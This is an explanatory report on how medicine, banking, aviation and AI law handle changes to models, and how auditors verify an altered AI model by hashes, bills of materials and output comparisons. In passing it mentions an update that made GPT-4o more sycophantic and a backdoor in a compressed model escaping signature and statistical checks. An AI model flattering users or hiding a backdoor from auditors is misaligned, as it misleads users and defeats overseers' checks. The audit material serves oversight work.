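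In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, and ISO must review it after three years. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the quality of their data, testing, and monitoring in use. Manufacturers that follow it combine the evidence in a reasoned safety argument. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* (Talasila, 2026) offers a checklist for assessing how an update under Regulation 156 affects the safety documents that ISO 26262 requires.

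These proposals replace some of the missing evidence about a network's structure with evidence about its data and performance. None provides a general way to show that retraining has left part of a network unaffected. They also suit a component with a narrow job, such as detecting a runway, better than a general-purpose assistant whose operating conditions include almost anything a customer might type.

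### What engineers can isolate in practice

Engineers can still keep a change separate from the original model, for example by putting it in a removable adapter that isn't merged into the original weights. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, so the company can rely on its earlier tests if the serving software and settings are also the same. But any function may change while the adapter is on.

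The company could therefore use the adapter only for billing questions and send everything else to the original model. If its router mistakenly sends 1% of other questions to the adapter, accuracy on other questions can fall by at most one percentage point, even if the altered model gets all the misrouted ones wrong. This limit doesn't depend on how the adapter works, but the company has to measure the router's error rate on realistic questions. Someone who disguises other requests as billing questions could reach the adapter far more often. The company also needs a rule for switching models when a conversation moves from an invoice to a technical fault.

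A filter separate from the model can enforce a narrow safety requirement. For example, ordinary software could block any answer that contains the customer's stored card number. Changing the model doesn't alter the filter's code, so earlier tests showing that the filter recognises the number in given formats remain valid. But the altered model might start writing the number in words or splitting it across two messages. The FAA's 2003 guidance allowed approved software to be reused only if, among other conditions, its inputs had an equivalent range and type. The company should likewise test the filter on the altered model's answers, especially if the filter is itself a neural network trained on the original model's answers.

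Such a filter can stop a harmful answer, but it can't restore a lost ability. If the edit made the assistant worse at explaining invoices, the company has to repair the model or send those questions back to the original model.

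## How do medicine and banking approve changes to products and models?

Regulators of medicines, medical devices and bank models mostly can't trace how a change affects each part of a product. For example, nobody can list every effect that a larger fermentation tank has on a protein. Regulators rely more on comparing the whole product before and after the change, often using a method and limits they set beforehand. This comparison doesn't require separable parts, so it looks better suited to neural networks than the change-impact analysis used in aviation.

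### Approving device changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps to diagnose or treat patients. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a machine-learning device, this could mean a submission after every retraining. In December 2022, Congress wrote into law an alternative in which the manufacturer describes future changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new authorisation.

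FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan with three parts, which the 2024 edition describes in detail. Suppose a program checks brain scans for signs of stroke, and its manufacturer expects hospitals to buy new scanners.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes planned and the performance each must reach | Retrain the model on images from two new scanners |
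| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria set in advance | Test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | Retraining could harm results on old scanners, so test those too |

A plan can cover only changes specified in advance. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) reports that the FDA recommends including a limited number of specific modifications. To make a significant change that isn't in the plan, or a planned change that fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device illegal to sell. Changes too small to need authorisation don't belong in the plan, and the manufacturer only has to record them.

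The law also limits how far devices can drift through successive changes. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A modified version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

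Most AI devices still have no such plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The main change in 2026 came on 2 February, when the quality-system rules that manufacturers must follow when they use a plan incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the standard's requirements substantially similar to the old ones. FDA's parallel guidance for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), was still a draft in May 2026.

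### One device before and after an update

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses lung CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease that is hard to tell apart from similar ones. In a study of 300 patients, it flagged 41% of those with IPF (its sensitivity) and left 87% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA criticises how Imvaria judged these figures. Imvaria compared sensitivity with that of experts who applied strict criteria, but specificity with a fixed 80%, and each choice favoured the device. The FDA called the uncertainty about the device's benefits high, but authorised the device and required a further study after launch.

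In November 2025, the FDA cleared a change plan for Fibresolve (FDA, 2025). The plan permits a new model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Any new version must be non-inferior to the previous one.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that Imvaria developed next. The developers kept the version 1 network, trained a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined the two outputs. If any of the extra inputs is missing, the software uses version 1 alone. They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, with a margin of ten percentage points.

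| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since neither interval comes near a ten-point loss. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also report a p-value of 1.00 from McNemar's test, which readers could mistake for evidence of equal accuracy. The test appears to have compared how many patients each version flagged, and both flagged 63. It would have given the same p-value if version 2 had been wrong about all ten.

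The margin is harder to defend. Version 1 found 34 of the 83 patients with IPF, so a ten-point loss would mean missing about eight more, or a quarter of those it had found. Imvaria derived the margin from the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. A smaller original study would have had a wider interval, so the same method would have allowed an even larger loss.

The test data have limits too. The formal test used all 300 patients, but only 137 had scans as thin as the device's label requires, and only 40 of those had IPF. The protocol called for checking that version 2 was non-inferior in subgroups, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup comparisons as exploratory. Data from the same patients, recorded from 2005 to 2018, had already supported the original authorisation. If Imvaria keeps choosing new versions by their results on these patients,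 the test will gradually become less useful.

The paper, which Imvaria's chief executive co-wrote, states that the change plan was part of the original authorisation. But the FDA's summary of that decision mentions no plan, and the FDA's 2025 clearance describes the plan as an addition. An auditor should therefore read the regulator's documents as well as the manufacturer's account.

### Medicines made in a new way

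Biological medicines, such as antibodies and hormones, come from living cells, and a change in how a manufacturer grows the cells can alter the product. ICH Q5E, an international guideline from 2004, describes how to compare the product before and after such a change. The two versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and the manufacturer must know enough about the medicine to predict that any differences won't harm its safety or efficacy.

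The manufacturer starts with laboratory tests of the protein's structure, biological activity and impurities. If these leave doubt, it may also need to run studies in animals or people. The guideline warns that the routine tests used to release each batch are generally not enough, because manufacturers choose them to confirm ordinary quality rather than to characterise the product fully. Standard benchmarks for language models have the same weakness when a company uses them to look for side effects.

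This kind of comparison can miss the effects of a small change, as the case of Eprex, a hormone treatment for anaemia, shows. In 1998, its manufacturer replaced one stabilising ingredient with another. Over the next few years, more patients developed antibodies that attacked both the medicine and their natural hormone, and their bodies almost stopped making red blood cells. Researchers have proposed several causes, including substances that leached from the syringes' rubber stoppers. At its peak, the condition affected about two in 10,000 patients a year. Under the 3/n rule for rare failures, a trial would have to follow about 15,000 patients for a year without a case to rule out a rate that high.

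US drug rules have a counterpart to the device plan, the comparability protocol, which lets a manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance on the tests and limits for a future manufacturing change.

### The 80 to 125% rule

For an ordinary tablet, regulators can use a more precise comparison. Manufacturers need this comparison for generic medicines and for some major changes to their own products. In a typical study, healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers compare the drug's peak concentration in the blood and the total exposure over time, which is the area under the concentration curve. The new version passes this equivalence test, which uses a logarithmic scale, if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old lies between 80% and 125% for each measure.

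Suppose 24 volunteers take both tablets and their average exposure with the new one is 95% of that with the old. The natural logarithm of 0.95 is −0.051. If the standard error is 0.057, the interval extends 1.717 standard errors, or 0.098, on each side. It runs from −0.149 to 0.047, or 86% to 105% when converted back to percentages, so the new tablet passes on this measure.

| Average exposure, new compared with old | Standard error (log scale) | 90% confidence interval | Result |
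|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.057 | 86% to 105% | Passes |
| 95% | 0.124 | 77% to 118% | Fails |
| 92% | 0.030 | 87% to 97% | Passes |

The second tablet has the same average as the first, but it fails because people's results varied too much for a study of 24 volunteers to establish whether it is close enough to the original. The third almost certainly delivers less of the drug than the original, but it passes because the study shows that the shortfall is small enough.

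The limits come from a medical judgement that, for most drugs, a 20% difference in exposure doesn't matter. The upper limit is 125% because the test uses ratios. If one tablet delivers 80% as much as another, the second delivers 125% as much as the first. Since the whole interval has to fit within the limits, a tablet whose average is near either one will nearly always fail. In 2009, FDA scientists reviewed 2,070 studies of approved generics and found an average difference from the original of about 4%.

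Critics object that one pair of limits can't suit every drug. A slightly high dose of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding, so US and European regulators apply tighter limits to drugs of this kind. For drugs whose levels vary a great deal in the same person, regulators may allow wider limits, reasoning that patients already experience such swings with the original. Two generics can also both pass when compared with the original and still differ from each other. If one delivers 90% of the original's exposure and the other 110%, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 22% more.

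A result also applies only to the product in the study. The FDA approved a 300 mg generic of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL based on a study of the 150 mg tablet. Patients complained that the generic worked less well. The FDA eventually ran its own study of the 300 mg tablet, found that its peak blood concentration was only 75% of the original's, and announced in 2012 that the two were not equivalent. A company that tests its altered model at 8-bit precision and deploys it at 4-bit similarly assumes that results for one version hold for the other.

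### Changing a model at a bank

Banks use models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold against losses. From 2011, the main US guidance on these models was a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. Banks were expected to have their models validated by people who had neither built nor used them, with further validation after material changes.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced that letter. Two other federal bank regulators issued the same guidance, which they expect to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance keeps the earlier principle of "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. It doesn't set a margin or list changes that need approval. How much validation a changed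 model needs depends on factors such as its purpose, its importance and the scope of the change. Supervisors won't criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain in scope. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a customer assistant built on a language model. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to determine the controls for such excluded tools through their general risk management. According to KPMG, the regulators intend to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative models. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

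SR 26-2's advice on vendor products is useful even for models outside its scope. A bank may not receive the vendor's code, data or methods, but it should still try to understand how the model works and compare its outputs with real outcomes. The support company is in a similar position if it fine-tunes a model whose weights it can't see.

The European Union sets numerical thresholds for some model changes. Large banks may use their own models to calculate risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total of loans and other assets that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Under Delegated Regulation 529/2014, a bank needs its supervisor's approval to change a credit-risk model if the change would lower risk-weighted assets for credit risk by at least 1.5% across the whole group, or by at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. If the change meets neither threshold but would lower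 risk-weighted assets for those loans by at least 5%, the bank must notify the supervisor before making it. The European Banking Authority has since been working on revising these rules.

Suppose a group has €100 billion of such assets, of which €10 billion are mortgages rated by one model. A new version of the model lowers the mortgage figure to €8.7 billion. This is a drop of 13% in the mortgage figure and 1.3% in the total, so the bank only has to notify its supervisor. If the new figure were €8.4 billion, the change would exceed both approval thresholds. Some changes, such as certain changes to the definition of default, need approval whatever their size. The regulation forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones to avoid approval.

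These thresholds apply only to reductions, because the main concern is that a bank will hold too little capital. They don't measure accuracy. A new model could rate half the borrowers as safer and the other half as riskier, get most of them wrong, and leave the total unchanged, so independent validation has to catch such errors.

### What carries over to a language model

Before-and-after comparison works for neural networks as well as for tablets. Imvaria compared the two versions' results on the same patients, so it didn't have to show which functions each weight supports. A company can do the same with its AI assistant, and can agree in advance on the changes it may make, the tests and the margins.

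The hard part is choosing what to compare. Two measurements are enough for most tablets because both versions contain the same active ingredient, which generally reaches the rest of the body through the blood. If its concentrations in the blood match over time, its effects on the heart, the liver and everything else should match too. Nobody has found a comparable measurement for language models. A benchmark average isn't enough, since it didn't reveal the damage from Shapira and colleagues' edit.

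Biological medicines are a closer comparison for AI models, since no single measurement fully describes either. But manufacturers of these medicines can draw on decades of research into which features of a protein affect patients, and the problem with Eprex still surprised them. AI developers know much less about how a benchmark score relates to behaviour in use.

A device also has an intended use, which determines what its tests must cover. The developer of a general-purpose model can specify its planned changes and tests, but its acceptance criteria can cover only the functions it thought to name. A company that deploys the model for one job can write more complete criteria. The support company's plan might permit monthly retraining of one adapter on reviewed billing conversations, if every slice passes against the same original model each time. Moving to a new base model or letting the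 assistant issue refunds would fall outside the plan and require a new review.

But writing down an intended use doesn't make customers keep to it. Fibresolve's label restricts it to clinicians qualified in lung disease, who must weigh its result against other evidence, whereas anyone can ask a support assistant about painkillers or a family quarrel. The company can have the assistant decline such requests, but it must then test after every change that the assistant still declines them.

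The EU's thresholds suggest another useful measure, the effect of a change on real cases. The company could run last month's refund requests through both models and add up the value of the decisions that differ. It should count refunds wrongly granted and wrongly refused separately, or the two could cancel out.

Pre-agreed limits also protect people only if someone other than the seller has a say in them. A manufacturer of generic tablets can't replace the 80 to 125% rule with its own. Imvaria's margin allowed a large loss even though the FDA had cleared the plan that contained it. The support company has no regulator to approve its margins, so it would need a reviewer like the one SR 26-2 describes, with no stake in the release and enough authority to stop it.

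## What do AI laws and standards require when a model is altered?

Altering an AI model can create legal duties. In the European Union, these depend mainly on what people use the system for and how much computing went into the change, and much less on whether the model's other functions remain intact.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as medical devices, and systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, education and biometric identification. Explaining refunds isn't on the list, so the high-risk rules don't apply to an assistant that does this, however often the company alters it. They would apply if the company altered the assistant to rank job applicants.

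### When a change requires a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. These include requirements on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name.

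Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*) defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) (on the European Commission's *Article 43* page) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user.

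*Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, sets a lower threshold: it calls for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps to interpret a law but can't override its articles, and Article 3(23) requires an actual effect. A provider usually can't know whether retraining had such an effect until it has tested the altered model, so it may need much of the evidence for a new assessment to show that none is required.

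CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses several cases. CERRE is a regulation think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the series. In one case, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment didn't anticipate them.

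Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. It might change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings the vendor provides. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. CERRE does not resolve these cases, and in June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

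Suppose retraining leaves the system's overall accuracy at 80% but lowers its accuracy for applicants over fifty from 80% to 74%. The Act requires the provider to declare an accuracy level in the instructions for use, and an overall figure of 80% would still be correct. It requires figures for particular groups only where appropriate. The six-point loss could still breach the requirements on bias or risk management, but the Act sets no limit on how large a loss is acceptable. The provider has to set that limit and defend it if an authority asks.

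### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future changes in the first one. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) explicitly excludes changes to the system and its performance from substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) has a similar effect for other systems, because its definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan.

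This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that for most of the listed purposes no outside body reviews the plan. The provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it writes the plan, judges whether the plan is adequate and later decides whether a change falls within it. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure for the product. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad plan saves later work, but a vague promise to "retrain as needed" would hardly count as determining the change in advance.

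A planned change can also cause harm in a different system. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses system A to estimate patients' risk before surgery and system C to raise an alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. C uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients A rates as high-risk. The provider of A recalibrates it on newer data, under a plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients.

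Suppose the hospital treats an estimated risk above 10% as high, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 11% to 8%. C now applies its looser threshold to her, although nobody has tested whether that threshold suits patients like her under the new estimates. A's update is probably not a substantial modification, and nobody has changed C. The Act's definition covers changes to one system at a time, so it can exclude a side effect that only appears when systems work together.

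### Who answers for the altered system

Someone other than the original provider can take over its legal role. Article 25, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, makes a deployer or any other third party the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk
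- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The third case requires no technical change to the model. A company that builds a recruiting tool by sending CVs and a fixed prompt to a general-purpose chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company also becomes a provider if HR staff use its ordinary chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

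The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. A July 2026 amendment specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing and validation. Downstream modifiers often lack this information. With such access, a new provider could also run the original system beside the altered one, although the Act doesn't specifically require that comparison. The duty to help doesn't apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

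The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It also postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
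| Safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market when the Act's requirements would start to apply to it remains exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. According to a recital in the original Act, a significant change is in substance the same as a substantial modification. The exemption gives providers a reason not to update an old model, even if the update would improve it, because the update could bring the whole system under the Act.

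### The compute threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their systems. Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when someone who alters such a model becomes a provider too.

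The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. In May 2026, the Commission's page still listed only the original July 2025 version. According to the law firm Orrick's article *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change is significant for the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable models). The indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

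If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a fallback, which Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives as a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most capable models and a third of 10²³ for others.

To see how high this is, suppose the support company fine-tunes a model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens of customer conversations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, about two to compute the output and four to work out the adjustments. The total is

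6 × 7,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², about 80,000 times as much. The company would have to train on about 800 billion tokens to reach even this lower fallback. If it knew that the original developer had used 4 trillion tokens, the threshold would be a third of that, about 1.3 trillion, because the model's size cancels out.

The European Commission set the threshold high so that most developers can build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". It also expects a modification that meets the threshold to change a model significantly. Slaughter and May report that the Commission expects few modifiers to meet the threshold now but more to meet it in future.

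Training on that scale probably does change a model a great deal, as the second reason assumes, but much smaller changes can also have large effects. Examples are Shapira and colleagues' edit to a thousand weights and Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples. Weight edits, steering and merging may need almost no training, so they barely show up in a measure of training compute.

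In principle, the legal test could still cover such a change, because the threshold is only an indicator. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the significance of a change depends on the individual case. But the Commission's explanatory page describes the threshold almost as a fixed rule, saying that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

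A modifier that exceeds the threshold becomes a new provider and has to document only its own modification, including the changes made and any new training data. It doesn't have to show that the model's other functions are intact. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the altered one does too, and the modifier must also evaluate and reduce those risks. It has to notify the Commission within two weeks, and the European Commission (2025) asks for an estimate of the computing used, to two significant figures. The notice doesn't need to include a comparison of the model's behaviour before and after the change.

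### Changes below the threshold

Most altered models fall below the threshold, and the guidelines don't specify who is then responsible for the modification. Orrick interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require a modifier to tell the original provider what it changed. If the support company's fine-tuning introduces a new bias, that bias may never appear in the model's official documentation. Orrick advises providers to use their contracts to require modifiers to report changes, which is difficult when anyone can download the weights under an open licence.

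The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications count together. If a company uses 10% of the original computing in each of four rounds of training, no single round exceeds a third, but the total is 40%. Orrick recommends keeping a running total, since the Act already counts computing cumulatively when it classifies models by systemic risk. The question hardly matters for the support company. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens a month, it would take more than 6,000 years to reach the lower fallback threshold, though the side effects of fine-tuning could add up much sooner.

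### When developers alter their own models

The threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it uses. Under this reading, the update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic would not have created a new model.

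Developers must still keep their documentation up to date. The transparency chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, requires signatories to update a model's documentation when relevant information changes, including for new versions. The Code's safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, also requires a Model Report that explains why the developer considers those risks acceptable.

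A developer must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined that explanation. Such a change could be further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, or access to new tools. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the altered version. It must also generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

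The safety chapter covers risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a model that became worse at arithmetic, or less likely to accept a customer's correction, would not ordinarily need a new report.

The Code does allow one comparison with an earlier model. A developer can reduce some of its duties if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already passed a risk assessment. Among other conditions, the model's scores on benchmarks for the relevant risks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. This condition limits gains in dangerous abilities but does not cover the loss of useful ones. It also uses the word "negligible" without defining it, as Singh found developers doing in their claims about compressed models.

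### What the standards add

ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published TS 104 008, a specification for AI systems that change often. According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, the specification replaces occasional reviews with repeated assessment cycles. These start on a schedule or after an event such as a model update, a shift in the data or an unusual result.

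The organisation first collects the requirements that laws, contracts and its own policies place on its system. It then turns them into risks, metrics and thresholds that software can check. The support company might turn "give correct refund information" into a minimum accuracy of 82% on billing questions. After each update, the software would run the test, compare the result with the threshold and store the evidence. The company could review the results itself or give an outside auditor access to them.

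This is the closest of these schemes to a regression test, but a fixed threshold doesn't show that a function is intact. A model whose score drops from 95% to 83% after the alteration still passes. The company would need to add a separate metric for the loss relative to the original model. TS 104 008 appears flexible enough to include one, since the organisation derives its own metrics.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, an accredited body certifies an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. The organisation must repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed, so an auditor can ask to see its assessment of a new adapter. The certificate does not cover the altered model itself, and two certified organisations could use very different margins.

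### India and the United States

India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, published guidelines on AI security audits on 4 November 2026. Legal 500's *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026) explains that the guidelines sort systems into four tiers, from low to critical, by scoring eight factors such as possible harm, autonomy and the sensitivity of the data. Existing safeguards don't automatically lower the tier. A system can move to a higher tier if its operator can't reliably stop it, roll it back or put it into a safe state. This gives companies a reason to keep the original model available as a fallback.

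Low-risk systems need only a self-assessment or basic internal review. Moderate-risk systems need an independent audit at least once a year, and high-risk and critical systems need more extensive testing. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* adds that operators must keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models, datasets, prompts, tools and software in each system. An auditor could compare two versions of this record to see that a company had replaced a model or changed its standing instructions, but not how the change had affected the system's behaviour.

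If auditors find at least two critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion, the operator needs a new audit within three months, whether or not anyone has altered the model. The legal force of the guidelines is unclear. They often use mandatory language but specify no legal basis, starting date or penalty.

In the United States, the main state laws on advanced AI cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes in that total the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of one. Large developers must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so each sets its own threshold. New York's RAISE Act,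 as amended in 2026, largely follows this approach and takes effect in January 2027.

None of these EU or US rules sets a margin for lost capabilities or requires a question-by-question comparison with the original model.

| Rule or standard | Trigger | Evidence required | Who checks | Must other functions survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose | New conformity assessment | Usually the provider; an outside body for some biometric systems and products | Only as far as the Act's requirements, such as accuracy, depend on them |
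| Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | Significant change by a downstream modifier | Record of the change and new training data; risk assessment for the most capable models | The Commission's AI Office | No |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Change that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Updated Model Report | The developer, which sends the report to the AI Office | No |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Schedule, or an event such as a model update | Measurements against chosen thresholds | The provider or an outside auditor | Only if the provider chooses metrics for them |
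| ISO/IEC 42001 | Planned intervals and significant changes | Records of risk and impact assessments | Accredited certification body | No |
| CERT-In guidelines | Schedule set by risk tier, or a failed audit | Bill of materials and audit evidence | The operator for low-risk systems, otherwise an approved auditor | In part, because audits cover reliability and model drift |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Release of a substantially modified frontier model | Published transparency report | State authorities enforce publication | No |

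## How can an auditor check an altered model?

The laws and standards largely let companies decide how to compare a model before and after a change. An auditor therefore has to start from the company's own claim, for example that its support assistant flatters less and that its score hasn't fallen by more than two points on any group of billing questions. Before checking any scores, the auditor needs to know which model produced them.

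### Identifying the model

A cryptographic hash changes if even one byte of a file changes, and a digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a private key. The auditor needs hashes of the original model, the change (such as an adapter) and the deployed model. An auditor who also has the original model, the change and the exact procedure for applying it can rebuild the deployed file and compare hashes. A match shows that the deployed file is the original model with only the recorded change applied.

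Auditors can rarely check a compressed model by rebuilding it from published records. A developer may sign the full-precision weights, but users run a compressed file that someone else has usually made from them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a format for running compressed models on personal computers. None recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild its file byte for byte.

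The missing details can be as small as a compiler setting. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice, which can change the stored weights. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information. When they added the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each matrix, seven of eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. A company can make its files reproducible by using one compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

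A signature on the compressed file doesn't solve the problem, because someone who inserted a backdoor could sign it just as validly. Accepting an approximate match is also risky, since a targeted edit to the embeddings escaped the statistical check that Liu and Tsai tried.

The bill of materials has to cover more than the weights. For the support assistant, it should include hashes or version numbers for the standing instructions, steering vectors, filters, router, retrieved documents, serving software and sampling settings. Existing formats cover part of this. CycloneDX's ML-BOM lists a model's components, and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force records hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the compression tool. Liu and Tsai report that no specification they examined links the compressed file to its calibration data. This gap matters because Singh found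 that a different calibration sample could change an MMLU score by several points.

Even a complete bill of materials doesn't prove which model answered a particular customer. Cryptographic proofs can address this, but they are still far too slow for a support assistant. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), computing and proving one inference by a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model took about 13.9 hours, even though the proof covered only five of the computation's 163 chunks. If those five are a random sample, a fault in a single chunk would go unnoticed 97% of the time.

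Another method takes less computation but requires the provider to share the random seed it used to generate an answer. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares its tokens with the provider's. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this method detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens of output.

### What each kind of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What the auditor still can't establish |
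|---|---|---|
| The interface only | Losses on any test that uses prompts and answers | Which weights changed |
| Output probabilities | Much smaller changes, and changes in confidence | What caused them |
| Both sets of weights | Exactly which weights changed, and results on the auditor's own hardware | Whether customers get this model |
| The modification record | The training data, the number of versions tried and the date of the margin | Whether the record is complete |

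The auditor should ask for the modification record, including records of the failed versions. Picking the best of many versions on the same questions undermines the company's statistical guarantee, and the auditor could not tell from the weights or the answers that the company had done this.

### Does the interface serve the stated model?

An auditor without access to the servers can test whether the interface's answers come from the same distribution as a reference model's. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this by comparing answers token by token. Suppose two answers from the reference model match at 30 of 50 positions on average, as do two answers from the interface, but an answer from the reference model matches one from the interface at only 24. The distance between the models is then 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12, whereas it would be close to zero if the models were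 the same. The auditor can check whether a distance of 12 could easily arise by chance by shuffling the answers between the two groups many times and seeing how often the distance is at least that large.

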